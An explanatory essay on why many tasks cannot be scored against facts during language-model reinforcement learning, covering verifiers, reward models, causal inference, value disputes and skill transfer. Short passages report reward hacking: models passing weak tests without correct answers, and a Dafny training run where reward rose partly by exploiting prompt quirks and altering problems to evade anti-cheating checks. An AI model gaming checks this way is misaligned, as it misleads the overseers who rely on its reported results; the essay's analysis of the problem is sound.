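# Tasks that cannot be scored against facts during AI training: delayed outcomes, unobserved alternatives and value judgments

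## Scoring an answer by facts and scoring it by approval

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some answers can be scored against facts, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. For many other tasks, no such fact is available during training. The effects of career advice appear years later, nobody sees how a person's life would have gone with different advice, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a poem is good. In these cases, developers usually score answers by approval, which is a favourable judgment by a person or by a model standing in for people.

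### How a score changes a model

A language model writes text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, picks one, and repeats. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece in a vast body of existing text. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a pretrained model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A model that had gone through the later phases, called post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

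Reinforcement learning is part of post-training. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes the training loop. The software draws a question, the model writes several answers, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a 1 or a 0. The software then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers scored 1 become slightly more likely and answers scored 0 slightly less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model picks up habits that tend to precede a high score, such as checking a step before moving on.

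The training update uses one score for the whole answer, with no explanation of why the answer did well. Training therefore strengthens whatever behavior scored well, even if the score came from luck or a flaw in the scoring.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, write the goal of such training as a quantity to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y is an answer that the model π writes to it, and r(x, y) is the score. E is the average over questions and answers. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier version of itself, π_ref, and β sets its weight. Yin and colleagues set β to zero in their experiments. Training on facts and training on approval can use the same formula and differ only in where r comes from.

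### A score from a verifier

A verifier is a procedure that compares an answer with a fact or a test and returns a score that does not depend on whether anyone likes the answer. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the rule that Yin and colleagues use is short:

r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) ≡ a(x), and 0 otherwise

The software extracts the final answer, ans(y), from the model's response and compares it with a reference answer, a(x). The sign ≡ means equivalence, so 0.5 matches 1/2. If the question is 17 × 24, a response that ends in 408 earns 1 and one that ends in 398 earns 0, even if its working is clear.

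*Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where it applies: mathematics, using software that manipulates symbols or checks proofs; code, using test runs; formal logic; factual questions with an entry in a database; and games with a winner. A task is verifiable if a reliable verifier for it is available at training time, and providing one often takes work beforehand. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking a proposed answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key, and that a good set of test cases lets someone check code without reading it. Wei also lists the conditions that make a task easy to verify, including speed and low noise.

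### A score from approval

Lambert gives the example of someone who writes that they are panicking about speaking in public tomorrow. One reply tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and recommends rest. There is no answer key for scoring these replies, but people do prefer one to the other, and developers can collect those preferences.

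The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same query and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how much approval an answer would get. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers the reward model scores highly.

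Developers score answers with a second model, called a reward model, because training produces answers faster than people can read them. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, a single run on a small language model took about three hours and scored 1,024 answers in each of 60 rounds, or about 61,000 in all. Developers train a reward model once on a large store of past human choices and can then use it as often as they like. In Yin and colleagues' study, it receives the question and the answer but never a reference solution. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective", since developers want good answers and the reward measures predicted preference.

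### Right on the facts, right on the evidence

These two kinds of score closely match a distinction in moral philosophy. In the draft paper *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) called an act objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what there is reason to believe at the time. If someone has every reason to think an act will save a life, but it kills, the act is subjectively right and objectively wrong.

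Parfit renamed the two standards in his later book *On What Matters* and added a third. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* quotes the definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. The belief-relative sense replaces the evidence with what the agent believes, whether or not those beliefs are reasonable.

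In a case from Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty*, Jill, a physician, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, B or C. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes B would be best, and the evidence available to her supports C. Zimmerman objects to distinguishing several senses of "ought" here. If Jill asks what she ought to prescribe and is told that objectively it is A, subjectively B and prospectively C, the answer doesn't help her, because she can give only one treatment. He holds that there is a single moral "ought", and that it depends on the available evidence.

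Parfit keeps the several senses but comes close to Zimmerman on what to do. *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter, 2012) quotes him as saying that people deciding how to act can ignore the fact-relative sense. In Parfit's example, a hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, with equal probability, and water is rising. Flooding one shaft saves all the miners if it is empty and kills them all if it is not. Flooding both saves ninety for certain. On the evidence, the rescuers should flood both, since flooding only one saves fifty on average. But flooding both is certain to be wrong in the fact-relative sense, because anyone who knew where the miners were would flood the empty shaft and save all hundred.

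According to a review of Zimmerman's later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks cases of this type, which he takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, refute the view that obligation follows the facts. A conscientious person would knowingly choose the option that is not the best, and since a conscientious person does not knowingly do wrong, that choice is not wrong. The dispute is about what "ought" means. For judging how a model learns, it is enough that the facts and the evidence are different standards, and that the same act can be right by one and wrong by the other.

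### One piece of advice and two scores

An engineer with a secure job receives an offer from a startup. She tells a language model that the startup would pay her a third more, has clean audited accounts and has had two years of growing orders, and that her savings would cover six months. The model recommends taking the job and leaving her savings untouched. A rater reviews the same accounts, finds the reasoning sound and approves the answer. Eight months later the startup collapses, while her old employer, which would have kept her, is still in business. The startup's founder had forged the invoices, and no document available to the engineer, the model or the rater showed this.

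The advice was wrong given all the facts. Anybody who had known about the invoices would have told her to stay, and a verifier with access to the whole story would score the advice 0. But the advice was right given the evidence available at the time, and so was the rater's approval. The rater could also give that approval on the day of training, eight months before the collapse.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the model recommends the company because its name sounds lucky, and the company flourishes. Scoring by outcome gives the answer a 1, though a careful rater would reject it. The philosopher W. D. Ross once held that moral duties should be judged by outcome in this way. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, quotes him on a promise to return a borrowed book by post. Whether the sender has done their duty depends only on whether the book arrives, not on how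 carefully they packed it: "Success and failure are the only test". Ross later gave up this view. A verifier that checks only the final answer applies the same test, so botched working that reaches 408 by luck earns the same 1 as a correct derivation.

Luck of this sort matters less than it may seem, because reinforcement learning raises the average score over many answers. If one in fifty companies with good accounts fails because of forged invoices, advice to join such companies would still do well on average, and a model somehow trained on the outcomes would learn to give it. Training on factual scores can therefore teach a model to act well on evidence, provided that the score has the right form. If the score is the number of miners saved, flooding both shafts averages ninety, while guessing averages fifty. If the score is 1 for the best possible choice and 0 for anything else, flooding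 both always earns 0, while guessing earns 1 half the time. Training on the second score would produce a model that guesses, at the risk of losing all hundred miners.

Averaging does not help in the same way with a mistake that raters share. If most of them trust audited accounts more than they should, they will favour the same bad advice in every round, and more training will entrench it.

### Where the match is imperfect

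So a verifier approximates a fact-relative score, and approval approximates an evidence-relative one. Both approximations can fail.

A verifier can pass incorrect answers and fail correct ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls the first the only failure mode: the model finds solutions that pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. But a correct answer can score 0 if the answer key contains an error or the answer is in the wrong format. When Yin and colleagues analysed errors on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, 1.8 per cent of their starting model's answers had sound reasoning but a final answer in the wrong format. After training, the share was 0.8 per cent or less.

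Incomplete checks are probably the larger worry. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that proves whether a program meets its written specification. The reward included partial credit for programs that compiled but did not pass the proof. The model's reward rose quickly, but according to the paper, the increase reflected a mix of meeting the specification, writing valid syntax, exploiting quirks of the prompt, and altering the problem without triggering the checks against cheating.

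Some rewards called verification do not check answers against facts. *CPMobius* (2026) notes that developers who lack an answer key can have the model answer a question many times and treat the majority answer as correct. This score measures agreement among the model's answers, so if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, training rewards the mistake.

A rater approves or rejects an answer based on their own beliefs, which match the evidence-relative verdict only if they interpret the evidence well. A rater who shared Jill's hunch would approve drug B, although her evidence favoured C. The verdict also depends on whose evidence is used. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes what a person ought to do given the evidence available to her from what she ought to do given what *we* know, and a rater may have more or less evidence than the model that wrote the answer.

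Sometimes the rater knows the fact. Somebody who can multiply 17 by 24 will approve 408 and reject 398, so approval matches the answer key. Parfit noted in his draft that the two kinds of rightness coincide for a person who knows all the relevant facts. Reward models seem to pick up some of this knowledge from the choices they learn from. When Yin and colleagues trained one small model on competition mathematics, its score on MATH500 rose by 8.2 points with a verifier and by 7.2 with a reward model on the same problems. They suggest that a strong reward model may encode aspects of correctness. The engineer's rater had no such knowledge, because the fact that decided the engineer's case was in forged invoices that the rater had never seen.

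Tasks like hers raise two questions. The first is whether the skill a model gains on verifiable tasks transfers to tasks that have no verifier, so that training on arithmetic and programming also improves its advice about a job. The second is whether a model's good conduct must depend on someone's approval when no fact can score the answer in time.

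## What blocks the check: delay, the missing alternative and disputed value

A task can lack a verifier for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. After eight months it was clear that the engineer's startup would fail, but no amount of waiting would show how those months would have gone at her old firm. Even if two people knew in full how both choices turned out, they could still disagree about how much a secure job is worth.

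### Wei's five conditions

Wei proposes that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, a rule he calls verifier's law. He breaks verifiability into five conditions.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely.
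5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to a single problem.

One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. Software can quickly test whether the eleven fit without overlapping, and can rank any two arrangements by the size of the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly guesses and checks, worked on this problem.

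The fifth condition is the easiest to do without. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, mark each answer right or wrong. Wei points out that averaging those marks over many problems gives a graded score, so a model that solves 63 of 100 problems scores 0.63.

"Proportional" suggests a measured ratio, but Wei does not give one. His evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on tests of long software tasks, finds the same bias in those tests, which rarely include tasks that are hard to grade. Benchmark results are therefore good evidence that models master checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence of how they do on other tasks.

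### Delay

A delayed outcome is a result that will become observable, but too late to serve as an ordinary training reward. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population. The question has a factual answer that researchers could eventually find, but not quickly enough to meet the condition of speed.

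Adding more cases does not fix this, because each round of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous round changed. If each score takes a time D to arrive, then n successive rounds take at least

n × D

If each round must wait a year for its outcomes, ten rounds take ten years, and the 60 rounds that Yin and colleagues ran in about three hours would take 60 years. A developer who follows a million people in the first year instead of a thousand measures more precisely how well the first model's advice worked, but cannot start the second round any sooner.

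The developer could start a new batch of cases every month without waiting for the last one to finish. That would produce more data, but the first twelve batches would all come from a model that had not yet learned from any results. The world also changes during the wait. The model may learn advice that worked for people who joined startups in a boom just as a slump begins.

An election forecast may resolve in weeks, but Patel says in *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, that verifying conceptual breakthroughs in mathematics can take up to a century. That is too late to help anyone training a model today.

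Developers can avoid some of the wait, for example by training on old cases whose outcomes are already known. But old records show only what happened after the choice each person made.

### The missing alternative

To say that advice helped someone is to compare two outcomes. Statisticians write Y(1) for how a person fares with the advice and Y(0) for how the same person fares without it. These are the person's potential outcomes, and the effect of the advice on that person is

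Y(1) − Y(0)

Only one of the two outcomes happens, and the other is counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect. His example is a fourth grader who could spend a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The test at the end of the year gives a score only for the programme the child took.

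Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives four more years. With the new surgery, she would have died after one. Her doctors see only the first outcome, so they cannot know that the surgery would have shortened her life by three years.

Studying more patients does not supply the missing outcomes. *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) points out that each additional person adds one outcome that researchers can observe and another that they cannot. With a thousand patients and two possible treatments, at least a thousand of the two thousand potential outcomes are missing.

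The table gives invented well-being scores, from 0 to 10, for four people with and without a piece of advice. No real observer could fill in the whole table.

| Person | With advice, Y(1) | Without advice, Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Dev | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Average | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

On average, the advice raises well-being by half a point. Suppose that only Ana and Ben take it. An observer sees well-being scores of 7 and 6 for them, and 5 and 1 for Carla and Dev. The first pair averages 6.5 and the second averages 3, so the advice appears to raise well-being by 3.5 points, seven times its true average effect.

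Most of that 3.5-point difference was there before anyone gave any advice. Without advice, Ana and Ben would have averaged 6, while Carla and Dev average 3, which accounts for 3 points. Only the remaining 0.5 is the advice's effect on Ana and Ben. If Carla and Dev had taken the advice instead, the same comparison would have given 3.5 minus 6, or −2.5, and good advice would have looked harmful. A model trained on comparisons like these would count differences between the people who take advice and those who don't as effects of the advice.

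A randomised trial removes this bias by assigning the advice at random. The six ways to choose two of the four people give comparisons of 3.5, 2, 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −2.5, which average exactly 0.5. Any one trial with four people can be badly wrong, but a trial with thousands will usually come close. Holland calls this the statistical solution, which estimates the average effect for a population instead of the effect for one person.

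Even a very large trial would not show who gained. Suppose researchers ran one on thousands of people, a quarter of them like each person in the table. They would learn that people with the advice score 7, 6, 4 and 3 in equal numbers, and that among people without it, half score 6, a quarter score 5 and a quarter score 1. They would not learn what any one person would score both with and without the advice. In the table, two people gain, one loses and one stays the same. But the trial results would be identical if the person who scores 7 with the advice would have scored 1 without it, and the other pairs were 6 and 6, 4 and 6, and 3 and 5. Then one person gains six points, two people lose two points each, and the average effect is still 0.5. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) warns that a few extreme cases can pull the average so far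 that it misleads about how many people benefit.

Holland's other solution, which he calls scientific, is to assume that two situations are alike in every way that matters. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the room light up concludes that it would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier. If the light had been flickering on its own, the conclusion would be much less safe. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) suggests comparing identical twins, one treated and one not, which works if genes are the only other thing that affects the result.

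Software comes much closer to this ideal than people do. A developer can make two identical copies of a program, apply a different fix to each, and run the same tests on both. The training loop relies on such comparisons between several answers to one question. But an engineer with one job offer can't both take it and turn it down. Only one answer gets a real trial, so advice to her fails the condition of graded reward. It also fails the condition of low noise. In the table, well-being without advice ranges from 1 to 6, while the effect of the advice ranges only from −1 to 2, so a person's score mostly reflects how they would have fared anyway.

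Training can still learn from average outcomes, as with the forged invoices, and comparing the averages is fair if the advice each person gets is chosen at random. But the missing alternative makes it impossible to score one piece of advice by the difference it made to one person. Some questions have no missing alternative. A forecast that the startup will still be in business in a year can be checked with one observation a year later.

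### Disputed value

Suppose two sisters listen to a eulogy for their father. Both know that he drank for twenty years and then stopped, and both saw how the mourners reacted. One thinks an honest speech would have mentioned the drinking, while the other thinks a funeral is the wrong place for it. Learning more about their father would probably not settle their disagreement.

A judgment is value-laden if people might still dispute it after learning every non-evaluative fact. One test is to imagine giving both sides a complete record of what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If they would still disagree, the obstacle is neither delay nor a missing alternative.

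The same thing happens in technical fields. Suppose a central bank must either raise interest rates or hold them steady, and suppose it knows exactly what each choice would do, as no real bank does. Raising rates would bring inflation of 2 per cent and unemployment of 6 per cent. Holding would bring inflation of 4 per cent and unemployment of 4.5 per cent. One simple way to compare the two is to add up the harm:

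harm = (inflation − 2) + w × unemployment

Here 2 per cent is the bank's inflation target, w is how bad a point of unemployment is compared with a point of inflation, and lower scores are better. If w is 1, raising rates scores 6 and holding scores 6.5, so the bank should raise. If w is 2, raising scores 12 and holding scores 11, so it should hold. The answer changes when w passes four thirds. Economists can supply every other number in the formula, but more data on prices and jobs will not determine what w ought to be.

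A government could settle the matter in practice by writing a value of w into law. A verifier could then score the bank's decisions, but only on how well they fit the law. Someone who thought the law undervalued jobs would still have the same objection.

Some apparent disputes about value come from unclear goals, and others are partly about facts. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, and gives an unclear goal as one reason. A client who asks for "a cleaner website" may not have said what they want, and a short conversation can fix that. Two people who argue about longer prison sentences may disagree about whether the sentences deter crime, in which case evidence could help them agree. But if one of them thinks criminals deserve long sentences whether or not they deter anybody, evidence won't resolve that part of the disagreement.

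People's reactions to a eulogy are also facts. A questionnaire after the funeral could establish how many mourners liked it, and a verifier could compare a model's prediction with the result. But a eulogy can please every mourner and still be dishonest. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about its merit beyond these reactions, so a developer who wants to score it has to do so without an agreed answer.

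A task whose value is disputed fails Wei's first condition. He calls the condition objective truth but explains it as everyone agreeing, which is different, since people once agreed, wrongly, that the sun went round the earth. Agreement is enough for developers to write a score. When people disagree about how good a eulogy is, developers lack that agreement, whether or not there is a true answer.

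### Checks that cost too much, cannot be repeated or are dangerous

Sometimes a check is possible but expensive. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, counts a task as easy to verify when checking an answer takes less work than producing one. Examples are writing code and finding a web page, since anyone can click the link to see whether the page exists. Wei notes that checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. But fact-checkers don't have to wait years for an outcome or imagine what would have happened otherwise, so a developer with enough money can get more checking done by hiring more of them.

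A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says that developers now have to spend millions of dollars to build benchmarks, and wonders whether this can continue. A bigger budget would solve that problem, but it would not help the two sisters.

A task can also look uncheckable because the models attempting it are weak. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* compares twelve models, released over three years, on the same task of reproducing a piece of research. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade. Anyone who judged the task by those attempts might have wrongly concluded that it could not be checked.

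Other tasks are easy to check but hard to attempt repeatedly. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a model can attempt it many times in parallel from the same starting point. His example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications as a person would. Success is easy to verify, for instance by checking whether an item was ordered, yet models have improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding and mathematics.

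In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel attributes the slow progress partly to how much practice models need. He says that a common training method has a model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. For a coding task, a developer can give each of a thousand agents its own copy of the same software. But a thousand agents can't all practise the checkout on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel accepts that there are other reasons, including a shortage of good images and video in pretraining.

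Developers can get round this by building copies of the websites. Patel sees no such option for winning court cases, running a business or getting a candidate elected, because a model learning these tasks has to act in the real world for months or years. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it.

The AI researcher Karpathy makes a similar point in *Verifiability*, saying that a model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. The first two conditions add to Wei's list because they are about making the attempts, while Wei's condition of scale is about checking many solutions at once. For example, nobody can found the same business a thousand times, even though a panel of investors could read a thousand business plans in parallel.

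For computer use, the obstacle increasingly looks like a matter of engineering. In an earlier interview with Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas called slow progress there a "temporary lapse". *UI-Mate*, a paper on models that operate software, describes how developers can now build practice tasks automatically. According to *UI-Mate* (2026), writing them by hand is expensive because the instruction, the starting state and the reward must all fit together. The paper's method gives each task a starting state E₀, a finished state E*, and a checking program R that must satisfy

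R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

The checker must return 0 before anyone has done the task and 1 for a known correct result. A checker can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If the instruction is to order a blue mug and the checker tests only whether an order exists, it returns 0 at the start and 1 for a blue mug, but also 1 for a red one. The method therefore has a second stage that tests and repairs the checkers.

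Patel's argument is stronger for court cases and elections, but in those cases it overlaps with the obstacles already described. A verdict comes late, and nobody sees how the jury would have responded to a different closing speech. A perfect simulator would remove both problems, since it could simulate years in minutes and replay the trial with another speech. How much a real simulator would help depends on how good it can be.

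Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* gives reasons for caution about training in simulation. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot could then walk without further changes. Researchers who tried the same approach with hammering a nail had less success. Unlike a floor, a hammer moves in the hand, and a slight error in the simulated forces can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer. The article argues that other people are even harder to simulate, and that almost every office job involves them.

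It also reports rapid progress on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as social work and real estate. The best score rose from 47.6 per cent to more than 85 per cent in about a year. But each task starts with a document and ends with a new one, so a model can do well without dealing with a client who changes their mind.

Finally, some checks are too dangerous to run. The surest way to learn whether an AI system would misuse control of a power grid is to give it that control, and *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* discusses why safer tests do not settle such questions.

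### Six tasks and their obstacles

Most real tasks have more than one obstacle to checking. The table sorts six of these tasks, and its last column gives a part of each task that a checker could test immediately.

| Task | Delay | Missing alternative | Disputed value | Checkable now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a diet | Years, for effects on disease | How the same person would fare on another diet | Pleasure in food against a longer life | Nutrients and cost |
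| Advising on a career | Months to decades | Life in the other job | Security against income or interest | Salary and contract terms |
| Setting interest rates | Months to years | The same economy at another rate | Inflation against unemployment | Whether the calculations are correct |
| Writing a eulogy | Little | Little | Honesty against comfort, and style | Names, dates and length |
| Resolving a moral dilemma | None if the case states the outcomes | None if the case states the outcomes | Nearly everything | Whether the argument contradicts itself |
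| Choosing a research direction | Years, sometimes a century | What other directions would have found | Which questions are worth answering | Whether a pilot experiment works |

The diet comes closest to a pure case of delay, because most people agree that less heart disease is better and a long trial could estimate the average effect. But if one person wants to know whether the diet helped *them*, the alternative is still missing, because no one can observe how that person's health would have turned out without the diet.

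The effects of interest rates are harder to test than those of diets, even though a central bank has excellent data. Researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to two diets, but a central bank sets one rate for its whole economy. It can compare its decision with decisions in other countries or decades if it assumes that conditions were similar enough.

When philosophers pose a moral dilemma, they usually specify the outcomes, so only the question of value remains. A doctor deciding whether to hide a grim prognosis from a patient must also guess how the patient would take the news and what they would do with their remaining time if they knew.

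The choice of a research direction takes the longest to judge, and it is particularly hard to find out what the alternative would have produced. A laboratory that spends five years on one approach and fails can't tell whether the approach it rejected would have failed too, and if it succeeds, it can't tell whether another would have succeeded sooner.

Splitting a task into parts often makes some of it trainable. The engineer's question has at least three parts. The first is a forecast of whether the startup will survive the year, and developers can score many such forecasts once the year is over. The second is whether people in her position do better on average by moving, which a trial or a careful comparison could help answer. The third is how much security she should give up for a higher salary. This is a value judgment about her own life, so a sensible adviser would ask her.

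Scoring only the checkable parts of an answer can make the whole answer worse. If a developer rewards a eulogy for correct names and dates and ignores everything else, an accurate list scores as well as a good eulogy. Partial credit caused a related problem in the Dafny training run. A developer can reduce the risk by also scoring the eulogy's tone, but that score has to come from someone's approval.

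## The view that skill learned on checkable tasks carries over

A developer may be able to improve a model's eulogies without scoring any. If practice on mathematics and software makes the model better at planning and at finding faults in its own drafts, those skills could also improve a eulogy or the engineer's career advice, although neither has a verifier.

Patel calls this view the big research bet of the AI laboratories. They train models on verifiable tasks in many environments, which are simulated settings that each contain a task, the tools for doing it and a checker. For example, an environment might be a copy of a software project with one feature missing, along with tests for that feature. The laboratories hope that a model with enough of this practice will handle work for which nobody could build an environment. Patel's example of such work is giving better advice than Lyndon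 Johnson could on winning a Senate seat in Texas in 1948. He is sceptical, and considers it an open question whether even a trillion dollars' worth of environments would be enough.

### Habits that many tasks share

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, propose that models practise by recreating existing software. Each task comes with a detailed specification and a working original, and a checker tests whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. To rebuild an encryption tool of 10,000 lines, a model has to follow long instructions precisely, notice and recover from its own mistakes, and keep going through setbacks instead of settling for something that looks good enough.

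Training can strengthen habits such as planning and comparing options even though nobody scores them directly. A model will finish more coding projects if it plans the order of its work, and it will pass more tests if it sketches two designs and drops the worse one instead of committing to its first idea. Rewarding those results therefore makes planning and comparing more likely, along with the code itself.

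Training in many environments favours general habits over tricks that work in only one. If a model practises in 1,000 environments, knowing where the export button is in one accounting program helps in just one of them, while rereading the instructions before finishing helps in nearly all. With only three environments, the model could get most of the reward from memorised tricks.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares this with the history of pretraining. He told Patel in February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that the early language model GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text, and that progress on that text did little for other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, roughly as if it had fitted a line to the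 data. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He says reinforcement learning doesn't aim to teach every skill, just as pretraining never tried to cover every possible sentence.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Barnett and colleagues estimate that a person spending five minutes on each would need about six years of unbroken work to do them all. They calculate that developers would need tasks amounting to something like 10,000 years of human work for reinforcement learning to use as much computing power as the pretraining of a leading model. That is about the labour that went into the video game *GTA V*. Their essay makes a forecast and reports no experiment, and their company was hiring engineers to build training environments. They expect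 that a model trained by copying software could still lack competence at management and planning outside software.

Software also gives unusually clear signs of failure, such as a crash or a failed test, and the model learns from them to go back and fix its work. A eulogy with a cruel joke produces no error message, so the model can fix it only if it can already recognize that the joke is cruel. Copying encryption tools is unlikely to teach it that.

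### Knowledge that pretraining already supplies

Proponents answer that the model has this sense before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining text includes eulogies, reviews of novels, letters of advice and complaints about bad advice, so a model that predicts such text well must have learned a lot about what people admire and regret. On this view, later training only has to get the model to use that knowledge.

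In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel that language models have a "wonderful prior" over the tasks people care about, meaning that they start with a tendency towards sensible answers. Older game-playing systems scored almost nothing for a long time while they learned the basics, but a language model can already do some of each task, so it earns rewards from the start. Douglas thinks this is why some experiments get a large gain from a single training example. The example teaches the model to use habits it already has, such as backtracking when a line of reasoning fails.

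A small calculation shows what drawing out could mean. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each try, it will nearly always fail on a single try, but it will succeed at least once in a hundred tries about 87 per cent of the time. Patel cited a Tsinghua University study which found that, given enough tries, models without reinforcement learning could answer questions as well as models with it. Douglas replied that the study probably used much less reinforcement learning than pretraining, and that Go and chess programs had gained knowledge beyond any human player's through reinforcement learning.

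If the Tsinghua result holds generally, it only partly supports the proponents' view. A hundred draft eulogies from today's models may well include a fine one. In mathematics, a verifier can pick out the correct answer and training can make it more common, but nothing comparable can pick out the fine eulogy. For the skill to carry over, practice on mathematics would have to make the model better at choosing among its own drafts in a different field.

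There is some evidence that models use shared internal patterns that could make this possible. Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, said in the same conversation with Patel that a pattern of activity his team had found using text about the Golden Gate Bridge also appeared when a colleague showed the model a photograph of the bridge. Larger models also share more of these patterns between languages than smaller ones do. If a model uses the same internal pattern for "this step doesn't follow" in both algebra and cover letters, training in algebra could improve its cover letters. However, finding that a model has a shared concept of a bridge doesn't establish that it has a habit of checking its work that carries over between tasks.

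The two mechanisms depend on each other. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that training GPT-2 to reason at length would have achieved almost nothing, because a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps.

### What the laboratories have seen

Amodei says that his company already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", but he gives no measurements. He puts the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. Part of his remaining doubt concerns tasks without a verifier, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. He fears that models will master everything checkable and carry much of that skill over to other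 tasks, but remain unable to do some of them.

Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes long reports, does well at a job with no simple test of success, and Brown calls it an "existence proof" that models can succeed without easily verifiable rewards. He is right, but it is weak evidence that skill learned on checkable tasks carries over, because OpenAI also trained Deep Research directly on open-ended work. OpenAI states in the system card, a document on how it trained and tested the system, that the training tasks ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended ones that a model graded against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria.

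The same doubt applies to an OpenAI model's gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the method as general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without software that checks formal proofs. Sheryl Hsu, a member of the team, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models had been very good at easy-to-verify tasks, such as problems with a single numerical answer. Olympiad proofs are harder to mark, but their validity doesn't depend on taste. Success after practice on hard-to-verify tasks also doesn't show that skill learned on easy-to-verify ones carries over.

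*Corecraft* provides a cleaner example of skill carrying over. Researchers trained a model in one simulated customer-support company, and its success rate on new tasks there rose from 25.37 to 36.76 per cent. It also gained 4.5 and 7.4 percentage points on two benchmarks outside that setting. Those benchmarks were checkable too, so the result supports transfer between environments but does not show whether skill transfers to tasks that cannot be checked.

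### The prediction that ability will stay uneven

If Wei's verifier's law is right, models will improve faster on tasks that are easy to check than on other tasks. Douglas himself expects some of this gap. He told Patel that AI might help win a Nobel Prize before it writes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer, because scientific work has more layers that can be verified.

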